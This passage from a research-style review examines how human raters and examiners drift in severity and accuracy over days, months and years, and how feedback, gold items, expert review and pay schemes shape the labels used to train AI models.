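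Evidence for the widening is weaker in more realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), users of an app on which people compete for prizes by labeling medical images judged sets of 80 images, deciding whether each showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Without feedback, they were only slightly readier to say "melanoma" when melanomas made up 20% of a set than when they made up 50%, and chance could explain the difference. This test was milder than one in which the share fell to 6% over hundreds of dots, so it doesn't rule out the effect in such work.

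When users received feedback, they were clearly more reluctant to say "melanoma" when melanomas were rare. They stayed cautious in the next set they labeled, even when they started it more than two hours later. A rater's standard could therefore depend on a batch they finished earlier in the day.

Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), novices were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of cancerous blood cells in which neither novices nor experts shifted their judgments significantly without feedback.

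Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and feedback after each trial strengthened this effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be inflated. The effect of rarity also seems to depend on the task. As harmful content becomes rare, a rater who searches long documents for a single harmful sentence may miss more of these sentences, while a rater who judges short answers one at a time may flag more answers.

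### Fewer tweets called hateful

Raters can also apply a label less often as they work through a set of items, even when the mix of items is meant to stay the same. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 908 online workers who each labeled up to 50 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Workers were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Overall, they called about 30% of tweets hateful and 56% offensive. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes the effect as small.

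Some of the decline may come from differences between the tweets. The researchers shuffled each batch only once, so all 15 workers assigned to a batch saw the tweets in the same order. With 60 batches, the 60 tweets shown last may have been milder than the 60 shown first. The reported margins of error are about as small as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, but there were only 3,000 tweets, each in a single position.

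If tweets typically differ by 30 percentage points in how often people call them hateful, chance differences in their order would typically create a rise or fall of about two points across a batch. Chance could therefore explain the fall in "hateful" labels fairly easily, but the fall in "offensive" labels less easily. Other people had already labeled these tweets for an earlier dataset, so an analyst could check whether the earlier labels also became rarer towards the end of the batches.

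*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that the workers changed. Some workers answered one question about all 50 tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other. The researchers chose at random which question came first.

| Label | Used in the first pass | Used in the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Hateful | 33.5% | 31.8% |

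Both passes used the same tweets, so differences between tweets can't explain the lower rates. Question order alone doesn't seem to explain the fall in "offensive" labels either, because other workers, who answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, called about 59% offensive whichever question came first. By the second pass, though, workers had done more labeling and had already read every tweet.

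Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the cause. Workers may also have become desensitised, so that later insults no longer seemed shocking. Or, after seeing the worst tweets, they may have started reserving the labels for tweets that bad.

None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Fatigue should lower the rates only if "no" is the easier answer, because a careless worker could just as well press "yes". The rate of "offensive" labels also stayed almost flat within the second pass, which is odd if the workers were getting increasingly tired. When Levari and colleagues kept the share of threatening faces constant, students called faces threatening about as often at the end of 800 trials as at the start, which is some evidence against a general tendency to say "yes" less often over time. It is weaker evidence against desensitisation, since computer-generated faces are probably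 less upsetting than hateful tweets.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving each worker a different random order and varying what they see first. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the tweets that follow.

| Explanation | After 50 harmless tweets | After practice on the full range of tweets | Labels most likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or boredom | Fewer "hateful" labels | Rate still falls during the batch | Any, including obvious cases |
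| Desensitisation | Little change | Rate still falls during the batch | Those for crude or shocking tweets |
| Revised standard | More "hateful" labels | Rate stays about the same | Those for borderline tweets |

Another test would be to compare labels from before and after a night's rest, since a revised standard should remain after the worker has rested. Workers could also rate how upsetting they find each tweet. If those ratings fall as "hateful" labels become less frequent, desensitisation becomes more likely, though workers who have revised their standard for "hateful" might also rate upset differently.

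## Do trained examiners drift over months and years?

Few crowdworkers stay on one task for years, so studies of them can't show much about slow change. Examination boards have the longest records because many of their examiners return for many rounds of marking and mark to a written standard. This is usually a scoring guide with anchor responses, sample answers that illustrate each score.

Boards also monitor their raters closely. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes an American test that students in 11 states and territories took in 2017. About 5% of the answers raters scored were gold items, mixed in with the ordinary ones. A second rater independently scored 15% of answers, and supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to recheck.

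Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) point out in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that when a board reuses a question, it needs to know whether this year's raters score it as the original raters did. The board can check by having the current raters score some of the old papers. This helps to keep results comparable, but it doesn't show whether any rater has changed, because different people may have scored the papers the first time.

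### A few weeks of scoring

*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders who marked an English essay for a national examination in England. The three groups were about equally accurate, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time, but individual raters varied significantly. Leckie and Baird suggest that some raters may suit some essays better than others. A rater who likes humor will look lenient on a day with several funny essays, even if their standards haven't changed. The raters knew they were being monitored, which may have made them more careful than usual.

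The American study avoided that problem because its gold items looked like any other answers. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to gold items, which were short written answers worth 0 to 2 points. They disagreed with the experts on roughly one answer in seven, usually by one point. The average error was 0.163 points on a rater's first day and changed by less than 0.0005 points a day. Over 30 days, that would add up to less than 0.015 points, under a tenth of the starting error. Raters gave these scores an average of about 16 days after they began, so the study is good evidence about drift over weeks but not over years.

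The error measure also ignores whether a score is too high or too low. Suppose a rater starts out one point too generous on a seventh of the answers and ends up one point too strict on a seventh. Their average error is the same at both times, even though they have become stricter. The study therefore shows that the raters as a group stayed accurate, but it could have missed some changes in severity.

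Some raters did become more or less accurate, and a model that gave each rater their own trend fitted the scores much better. But differences between raters accounted for only 3% of the variation in errors, while differences between answers accounted for 22%, with some answers hard for almost everyone to score.

New raters may improve more than this flat average suggests. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, tracked new essay raters and found that their accuracy rose with experience on average, though the rate varied between raters. If mainly beginners improve, a group with many experienced raters will show little change. But that explanation doesn't fit Leckie and Baird's results well, because their novices changed in much the same way as everyone else.

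### From one year to the next

Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, looked for drift across three rounds, from 2016 to 2018, of a test that several American states used. They compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same answers. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay scoring became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others.

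These changes hardly affected students' results. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from Measurement Incorporated, where the researchers worked, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point. The tests' scales were between 432 and 582 points wide, so the effect was under 0.25% of the range.

The effect on a single score could still be much larger. A student's result combines many answers, and strictness on one quality of an essay can offset leniency on another. This offsetting doesn't happen in a machine learning dataset that uses each label separately. The study also compares years rather than individual raters, so if some of the 2016 raters had left by 2018, their departure could have caused or hidden part of the change.

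Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) followed individual examiners for longer in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*. They studied a test of spoken Finnish as a second language, with 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees between 2009 and 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, but the size of the change depended on the type of experience, so it matters how tenure is counted. For example, five long sessions might affect a rater differently from twenty short ones, even with the same total number of examinees.

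In a companion paper, *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) found that the raters as a group also became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, the training and whether raters worked remotely all mattered. Changes like these are easy to mistake for the effect of experience. When a new lead examiner arrives, for example, the raters who stay have also gained experience. Having newcomers and veterans in the same session helps separate the two effects, since both groups work under the same lead examiner.

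Examiners therefore drift in different directions on different tests, and even when scoring different qualities of the same essay. This is evidence against a general rule that examiners get stricter or more lenient with time.

Drift can be much larger than in these examinations. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015) analyzed two years of scores for lessons by 458 middle-school teachers and estimated changes in teaching separately from changes in the raters. The quality of teaching changed little, but raters' severity changed a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept changing for nearly two years.

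The classroom raters also grew further apart over the two years, whereas the essay raters that Hoskens and Wilson (2001) studied drifted towards the average. A lesson is long and raters can attend to many different things in it, so their standards may have more room to diverge. But these trends explained less of the variation in scores than lasting differences between raters and their errors on particular lessons did.

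### How individual examiners differ

The 57 judges in Lunz's *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency* (1999) marked a practical examination in histology, the study of tissue under a microscope. The records cover 4,683 candidates and 17 rounds between 1987 and 1996, and the average judge took part in six rounds. Lunz put severity on a scale from 0 for the most lenient judge to 100 for the strictest, and picked out some judges to show the different patterns:

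| Judge | Rounds | Severity over the years |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 13 | Average of 64, never more than 20 points from it |
| 5 | 13 | Average of 27, never more than 20 points from it |
| 6 | 10 | Average of 43, steady after the first several rounds |
| 7 | 10 | Average of 43, but different from round to round |
| 38 | Three in a row, then a gap of four | Within a 10-point range |

Two other judges moved from relatively strict to relatively lenient. These examples show that examiners differ, but Lunz doesn't count how many judges followed each pattern, so we can't tell which is typical. Averages can also mislead. Judges 6 and 7 had the same average severity, but a candidate's result depended much more on the date with judge 7.

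The judges probably didn't all shift together by much. Lunz put the ten years on one scale by analyzing all the rounds at once, with a single level of severity for each judge. If all the judges had become more lenient, later candidates would have seemed more able. The candidates' estimated average ability didn't differ significantly between rounds, so the judges could have become much more lenient together only if the candidates had got worse at the same time.

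*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports less stability among raters of a national English writing examination between 2002 and 2014. Their severity and consistency changed enough that they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one round to the next. The Slovenian examiners discussed earlier were similar, as their severity in 2010 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in 2011.

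Ratings in the English examination were more stable when the same raters came back than when few returned and many newcomers joined. New colleagues may change how veterans mark, for example through discussions of difficult essays. But turnover can also make veterans look different when they haven't changed, because many models measure severity relative to the group's average. Suppose half the examiners leave, and their replacements are 0.6 points stricter than those who left. The group's average severity rises by 0.3 points, so every examiner who stayed appears 0.3 points more lenient. Having the veterans re-mark some old essays would show whether they had changed.

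Time away from rating may also affect raters' judgments. In the Finnish speaking test, raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent, which Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou attribute to losing contact with the other raters. But people who skip sessions may also be busier or less interested in the work, and might have been inconsistent anyway. It would be fairer to compare the same rater's work after a gap and after no gap. A long gap doesn't always change a rater's severity. Another of Lunz's judges twice missed four rounds in a row and still stayed within a 10-point range.

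### Why comparing beginners with veterans can mislead

Following the same examiners takes years, so researchers often compare, at a single point in time, people who have different amounts of experience. Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore (2022), in *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, asked 164 English teachers in Malaysia to score recordings of students speaking English. Each teacher scored six of the 30 students.

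| Experience of rating the national speaking test | Teachers | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | −0.20 |
| 1–3 years | 44 | −0.06 |
| 4–6 years | 57 | 0.03 |

Severity here is measured in logits, the units of the Rasch model, and the top and bottom rows differ by 0.23 logits. If a typical experienced teacher is equally likely to give a student a 3 or a 4, a typical teacher with no experience would choose the 4 about 56% of the time.

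The more experienced teachers in the table were stricter, but each teacher appears in only one row, so the table doesn't show whether any of them changed. The same pattern could arise if no teacher changed but the lenient ones stopped rating sooner than the strict ones. Teachers who began rating six years earlier may also have been trained differently from those who began recently.

The difference could also be due to chance. Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore report that it is highly significant, but their test bases its margin of error on nearly 7,000 scores, which came from only 164 people. Teachers with the same amount of experience differed from one another with a standard deviation of roughly one logit. With about 60 people in a group, chance differences in who was in each group would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 logits, nearly as large as the one they found.

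Teaching experience made even less difference. Severity was −0.10 for teachers with up to ten years' experience and 0.02 for those with more than twenty. The paper's discussion suggests that teachers become more lenient as they gain teaching experience, which contradicts these figures.

In the Finnish records, more experience was associated with slightly more leniency, the opposite of the Malaysian pattern. Both results could be right, because the tests and raters differed. But only the Finnish study followed raters over time, so it is much better evidence of how experience changes them.

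*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* also found no clear difference in accuracy between raters with different amounts of experience. Neither teachers nor raters with higher degrees were more accurate than other raters. Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects had errors 0.011 points smaller than those of new raters, but the margin of error included zero.

Raters on evening shifts had errors 0.012 points larger than those on day shifts, and this time the margin just excluded zero. The differences for shift and experience are both about 7% of the average error, so these results don't show that evening work matters and experience doesn't. The cause of the evening difference is unclear. Long hours are unlikely to explain it, since evening shifts lasted 3.75 hours and day shifts 6.5. Raters could also choose a shift in another time zone, so an evening shift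 might have fallen in a rater's afternoon.

Results on the qualification test predicted raters' accuracy better than experience did. After practising with feedback, raters had to match the experts on at least seven of ten answers in one of two sets. A score that was two points off failed the whole set. Raters who failed one set this way but passed the other later made errors 0.020 points larger than those of colleagues who had matched the experts equally often. The difference is small, but it suggests that organisers should consider the size of a candidate's mistakes as well as their number.

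### Does drift within a day add up?

In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners gave filmed performances lower scores late in a session. The examiners were assessing third-year medical students at Keele University in England, and watched the films on tablets between live students. A film counted as early if it was among the first eight performances an examiner saw. Different examiners saw the same film early and late, so a change in the students can't explain the lower scores.

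The average score was 19.9 early and 18.6 late, on a scale from 6 to 27. This 1.3-point gap is small (0.35 standard deviations), but it could matter to students near the pass mark. About 24% of all performances in the examination were within 1.3 points of that mark.

Contrast with the preceding students doesn't seem to have been the cause. Films averaged 19.5 after relatively strong performances and 18.9 after relatively weak ones. Contrast would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

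The effect may be smaller than the films suggest. Across all the scores, including those for live students, marks fell by only 0.06 points with each new performance, and even that decline could be due to chance. Early and late films were roughly eight performances apart, so a decline at that rate would lower scores by about half a point. Examiners also knew when they were watching a film, though it's hard to see why this would make them stricter later.

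Earlier studies of clinical examinations conflict even on whether scores rise or fall. Scores rose by 0.88% per station in one study and fell by 0.14% per station in another, while a third found no general trend. None of the three used filmed performances to hold the standard of performance constant, so the students may have changed instead of the examiners.

Examiners probably return to something near their usual standard between sessions. If they became 1.3 points stricter in every session and stayed that way, they would be 13 points stricter after ten sessions, on a scale only 21 points wide. The long-term records from other examinations contain no change close to that size. A board could test this by having some examiners score a film at the end of one day and others score the same film at the start of the next.

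## What does feedback from reviewers do to a rater's judgments?

Examiners stay close to a written standard partly because someone checks their work. A single batch of corrections can quickly change a rater's judgments. If a rater has been marking chatbot answers that contain mild insults as harmless, and a quality reviewer sends five of them back marked "harmful", the rater will probably mark the next such answer harmful.

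Rater calibration is any training, discussion or feedback that organizers use to align raters' judgments with a standard. Its main forms give raters different information and reward different behavior.

| Form | What the rater learns | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding with explained answers | The right answer and the reason for it, straight after each practice item | Applying the explanation to new items |
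| Gold items | Often just a pass, a fail or a running score | Matching the answer key, or spotting which items are gold |
| Review of finished work | Corrections or a score, often days later | Giving answers that the reviewer will accept |
| Group discussion | Colleagues' labels and their arguments | Having good reasons, or giving way to confident colleagues |

Onboarding usually ends with a test, so it selects raters as well as teaching them. A patent, *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, describes training in which people score practice essays and are told immediately whether each score was right and why. Only those who do well enough go on to real essays. This group will be more accurate than the average applicant even if the explanations taught them nothing. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, similarly reports that raters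 of preference data could start live work only if they agreed closely enough with expert labels.

A test can also favor people with particular tastes. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and applicants then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time. The artists' own rate of agreement was 80%, and an artist who matched the agreed answers that often would fail the test 37% of the time. The main task had no fixed standard, but the test had already favored people who shared the artists' tastes.

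Gold items often serve only to remove careless raters. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models as judges, altered some answers in simple ways so that they deserved a low score on some quality. It removed raters who repeatedly failed to score these answers low and had other people redo their work. Raters learn little from being removed. Explaining the answer to a gold item can teach them something, but organisers can't then fairly test the same rater on that item again.

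Discussion gives raters the most information but also exposes them to social pressure. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes weekly sessions in which people who labeled online comments reviewed the reasons for a label together. *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023) points out that annotation protocols and training seldom cover persuasion, authority or peer pressure. If a group's most senior member usually settles disagreements, its junior members may learn to predict that person's opinion.

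Raters may not need to train in person. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared essay raters who trained online, either from separate places or at a regional site, with raters who trained face to face. Each rater then scored 400 essays. The researchers found no clear difference in rating quality, and online training was considerably faster.

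### Learning the standard or learning the reviewer

Suppose a company's guidelines define a good answer as accurate and complete, but the reviewer, Carla, also likes short answers. Over three months of her corrections, a rater's agreement with her rises from 70% to 85%. The rater may have come to understand the guidelines better, or may have learned that Carla likes short answers. Either would raise agreement, but only a better understanding of the guidelines would improve validity, which is how well the labels measure what they are supposed to measure.

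The company can check whether the rater has learned the guidelines or just Carla's taste by asking a second expert, who has never reviewed this rater, to judge some of the same answers. The rater's agreement with the second expert should rise too if the rater has learned the guidelines, but stay about the same or fall if the rater has learned Carla's taste. This works only if the second expert doesn't share Carla's preference for short answers, so someone from another team would be a better choice than her office neighbor.

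Agreement can also rise without raters learning anything, when researchers remove some of the raters or items. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) began with 1,149,144 ratings of images. The researchers removed raters who failed simple checks, gave the same response to more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. This left 480,412 ratings, and dropping sets of items on which the remaining raters agreed too little reduced the total to 431,800. Average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Many of the removed raters were probably careless, but some may have had unusual tastes. Dropping the items that people disagree about also raises agreement automatically.

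### Does feedback make raters more accurate?

The clearest evidence that feedback can make raters more accurate comes from Attali (2020), *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*. In two experiments, some newly trained raters got immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, while others got none. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds improved accuracy, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation. The raters who got no feedback also scored responses, so practice alone can't explain the gain.

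Attali's approach gives newcomers the scores and explanations that other raters supply during ordinary scoring. This makes frequent feedback affordable, but newcomers will also learn any mistake the other raters share.

Not all feedback works this well. In Doroudi and colleagues' study, workers learned less from seeing an expert solution after an attempt than from just reading one. Hata and colleagues found that showing workers their scores on gold items made no clear difference. Feedback can even cause drift. In Lyu and colleagues' study, it led workers to narrow their category of "blue".

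Raters' own opinions of feedback are less reliable evidence. *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* found that raters value feedback that is immediate and concise and explains why a score was wrong, and that less experienced raters want feedback more often. This fits Attali's results. But workers in the study by Doroudi and colleagues slightly preferred a less effective kind of training, so the feedback raters prefer isn't necessarily effective.

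Researchers can find it hard to withhold feedback from a comparison group during real scoring. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods. They reported the results to table leaders, who each supervise a group of raters, and the leaders interpreted the reports and passed them on to the raters. Raters tended to drift towards the mean, with strict raters becoming milder and lenient raters stricter.

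Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare this feedback with a control condition, but the comparison failed. They believed the table leaders had contaminated it. A leader who learns that raters have been too harsh on weak endings, for example, may mention it to raters who are supposed to get no feedback, or to another leader. The raters converged while feedback was in use, but they might have converged without it. Separate sites with separate leaders would make a cleaner comparison.

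Chance error can also explain part of an apparent movement towards the mean. Every severity estimate contains some, so the raters who look strictest in one period will tend to look less strict in the next, even if nobody has changed. Chance error doesn't shrink the spread of the whole group, so a narrower spread in later periods would be better evidence of real convergence.

Even real convergence can make some raters less accurate. If most raters are too lenient and one applies the scoring guide correctly, that one will look too strict. Feedback that compares raters with the group average will push that rater away from the guide.

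### Thirteen weeks of expert review

Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, followed a project in which an expert reviewed raters' work. Teams from two companies labeled memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and smears. Two raters labeled each meme separately, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on the final labels. Each week the expert relabeled 100 memes that had been through this process, wrote a report on the errors, and discussed them with the team.

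The discussions with the consolidator seem to have helped. In the larger team, individual raters' average kappa with the expert was between 0.13 and 0.38, depending on the week, while the final labels' average kappa with the expert was between 0.46 and 0.61. The expert took no part in these discussions, so the raters weren't simply deferring to the person who would judge them. But some of the gain may have come from pooling two lists. If each rater overlooks half the techniques, the two lists together will contain more of them than either list alone, even without discussion.

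Bassi and colleagues also found that agreement between raters didn't reliably rise and fall with their agreement with the expert from week to week. They conclude that agreement between raters alone is a poor measure of correctness. This is reasonable, but the test was weak. With about 13 weekly values, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

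The expert counted 706 labels that shouldn't have been there, 1,102 techniques that the team had missed, and 193 cases where the team had marked the right words but named the wrong technique. In the larger team, errors were significantly less common over weeks 2 to 13 than in the first week, when the team had not yet received any feedback. Wrong labels peaked sharply in weeks 3 and 7 and fell soon after the expert discussed them, but missed techniques stayed common throughout.

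Bassi and colleagues think that wrong labels come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, while missed techniques have other causes, such as overload or wandering attention. The raters may instead have become more cautious. A rater who hears that they have been overusing "loaded language" can avoid further criticism by using the label less. The number of wrong labels will then fall even if the rater is no better at recognizing the technique, and missed techniques will stay common or increase. Counting how often raters used each label before and after a meeting would help show whether this happened.

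The study had no comparison group, as Bassi and colleagues acknowledge, and the raters' growing practice or the weekly change of memes could also have affected the results. A fall in errors after a peak is weak evidence that feedback helped, because an unusually bad week is usually followed by a more ordinary one anyway. And since the same expert gave the feedback and decided what counted as an error, the results don't show whether raters learned to apply the standard or to predict that expert's judgments.

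Expert review is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues also proposed a formula for deciding when to do it. If a team has an error rate of p and the expert finds and discusses Z errors, the new error rate is

p / (1 + bZ),

where b measures how much the team learns from each error. They use a b of 0.00046. Suppose the expert checks 362 labeling decisions, or about 100 memes, from a team that gets 80% of decisions wrong. The expert finds about 290 errors, and the error rate falls to 0.8 / (1 + 0.00046 × 290), or about 71%. As the team improves, each review finds fewer errors, so the expert should come less often.

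They estimate that a schedule based on this formula would have cost 4,716 units instead of 5,469, about 14% less. They warn against taking the comparison literally, because the formula only allows the error rate to fall, while the team's actual error rate rose sharply around the seventh and eleventh reviews. A manager who had lengthened the gaps between reviews because of earlier progress might have caught those increases late.

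### How OpenAI calibrated its raters in 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed early account of calibration for preference data. The researchers trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so this time the researchers stayed in close contact with the raters.

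New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs of summaries, they learned immediately which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main task, raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which helped to expose ambiguous wording. They then recorded how confident they were that one summary was better, on a nine-point scale.

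Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's pairs came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared pairs to measure agreement and showed raters some of their disagreements. Raters could also ask questions and discuss difficult pairs in a chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes talk through disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers paid by the hour so that raters didn't lose money by reading carefully. They also fired the lowest performers.

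The instructions listed qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no fixed rule for trading them off. They described making these trade-offs as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Part of the standard therefore existed only in the researchers' reactions. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined a good summary as one that was good according to their own judgment, so for their purposes, a rater who learned to judge as the reviewer did had learned the standard. A company that wants to know what its users prefer can't assume that a rater who agrees with its reviewers has learned what users want.

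On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the difference may be due to chance. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It was about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

The 95% could mean that discussion corrects mistakes. One researcher may notice an invented detail that the other overlooked, and both then choose the accurate summary. But the figure could also reflect persuasion. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and two researchers each pick it 84% of the time, independently. They will agree on about 73% of pairs. Now suppose they discuss the other 27% until they agree:

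| How they settle disagreements | Agreement | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| The one who is right always wins | 100% | 97% |
| The more confident one wins, and is right half the time | 100% | 84% |

When raters settle a disagreement by deferring to the more confident one, agreement rises just as much as when discussion corrects a mistake, but their choices are no better than before. Someone outside the discussion could have told these cases apart by reviewing the disputed pairs blind. For pairs that come down to taste, such as a brief summary against a fuller one, there may be no mistake to correct, and high agreement after discussion shows only that one rater has adopted the other's preference.

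### How recent projects check raters

Some organisers now try to check raters' effort without telling them what to prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The instructions told raters to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In the attention tests, only one answer was relevant to the request, so a careful person would pass whatever their tastes. If the request was for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise.

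Raters also had to explain every choice in writing during training, and 28% of their choices later. Auditors rated a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. The organisers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

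Written reasons are harder to fake than a click, but having to write them may influence the choice. A rater who knows that someone will grade the explanation may gradually come to prefer answers with advantages that are easy to describe, such as including the date, over answers with advantages that are harder to describe, such as feeling more honest. The organisers could look for this by comparing choices that required an explanation with similar ones that didn't, as long as raters knew before choosing whether they would have to explain.

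Organisers can also limit their own influence over the raters. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors judged results for questions the researchers had written. A separate team handled recruitment, quality control and all contact with the contractors, which made it harder for the researchers to steer them, even by accident, towards the answer they hoped for. That team could exclude contractors for failing attention checks or agreeing too little with other raters, but not for reasons involving the two metrics the study compared. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

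Other reviewers withhold their reasons. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on internal documents about contractors who evaluate and help improve OpenAI's models. The reviewers who check this work look for signs that a contractor has used AI, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation or very fast work. One document includes the instruction "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. It also bans AI detection tools as unreliable and requires reviewers to judge the overall pattern.

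Two of the contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this kind of work, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Keeping what reviewers look for secret makes sense for catching cheats, but it also leaves honest raters in the dark when they hear that colleagues have lost their jobs. They might start to write more plainly or wait before submitting, neither of which improves their judgments. Nobody has measured how often raters do this.

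### What data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the workers' side. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI companies, and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The respondents had a wide range of jobs, and many didn't compare chatbot answers.

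Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some said they got no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work, and one asked how anyone could improve without knowing why. A rater who gets no explanation knows that something was wrong but not whether it was their facts, tone or speed, so they may change something that was right.

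Reviewers can also be wrong. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for training AI, said they were an expert in business and that a non-expert had marked down their response. Managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and told people to raise their average by doing more tasks. An expert who follows this advice may learn to give the answer a non-expert expects.

Timers reward raters for working quickly. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each type of task, and more than half of them felt this was often too little time to do the task accurately. One worker for Telus, a contractor, described getting five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. A rater in that position has to rely on things that are quick to check, so someone comparing two long chatbot answers might look at the layout and opening lines and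 stop checking facts. If they do this for months, the weight they give each criterion may change permanently, though the survey didn't test whether anyone's judgments had shifted.

The penalties can be severe. About 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, and 88% of them went unpaid during the suspension. Some employers give regular feedback. One Telus worker reported weekly scores on quality control tasks, but said the training covered only simple cases, not the complicated ones that came up several times a week. Quality control tasks like these can miss changes in how a rater judges the hard cases, as easy gold items can.

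### Monitoring and paying raters without an answer key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company can check raters whose preferences may legitimately differ. In their model, a rater either judges a comparison carefully or chooses at random. To estimate how often the rater is careful, the company can compare the rater's choices with an expert's, or repeat comparisons to measure the rater's self-consistency.

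Checking against an expert can take a lot of data, because even careful people disagree. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 73% of the time, like Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, and repeats their own earlier choice 90% of the time. Another rater is careful on only 80% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest:

| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Difference |
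|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Agreement with own earlier choice | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

The difference in self-consistency is larger partly because the second rater has two chances to be careless on each repeated comparison. For the difference to be about twice the typical chance error, the company would need about 400 comparisons checked against the expert's answers, but only about 36 repeats. Liu and colleagues similarly find that checking self-consistency can work better than checking against experts.

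But a consistent rater isn't always a careful one. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat without reading anything. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Repeats could expose the random choices, but someone who always picked the worst answer would look very reliable. Repeats spread over several months also penalize raters who have learned something since their first choice. A company that pays for consistency over long periods may encourage raters to stick to their early mistakes.

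Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of paying for quality. Under a binary contract, a rater gets a bonus if their monitored quality is above a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with monitored quality. They worked out how far each leaves the company from the ideal case in which it could observe quality perfectly. If the company checks n items and each provides an amount of information I, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

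1 / √(I n log n) for a binary contract, and 1 / (I n) for a linear one.

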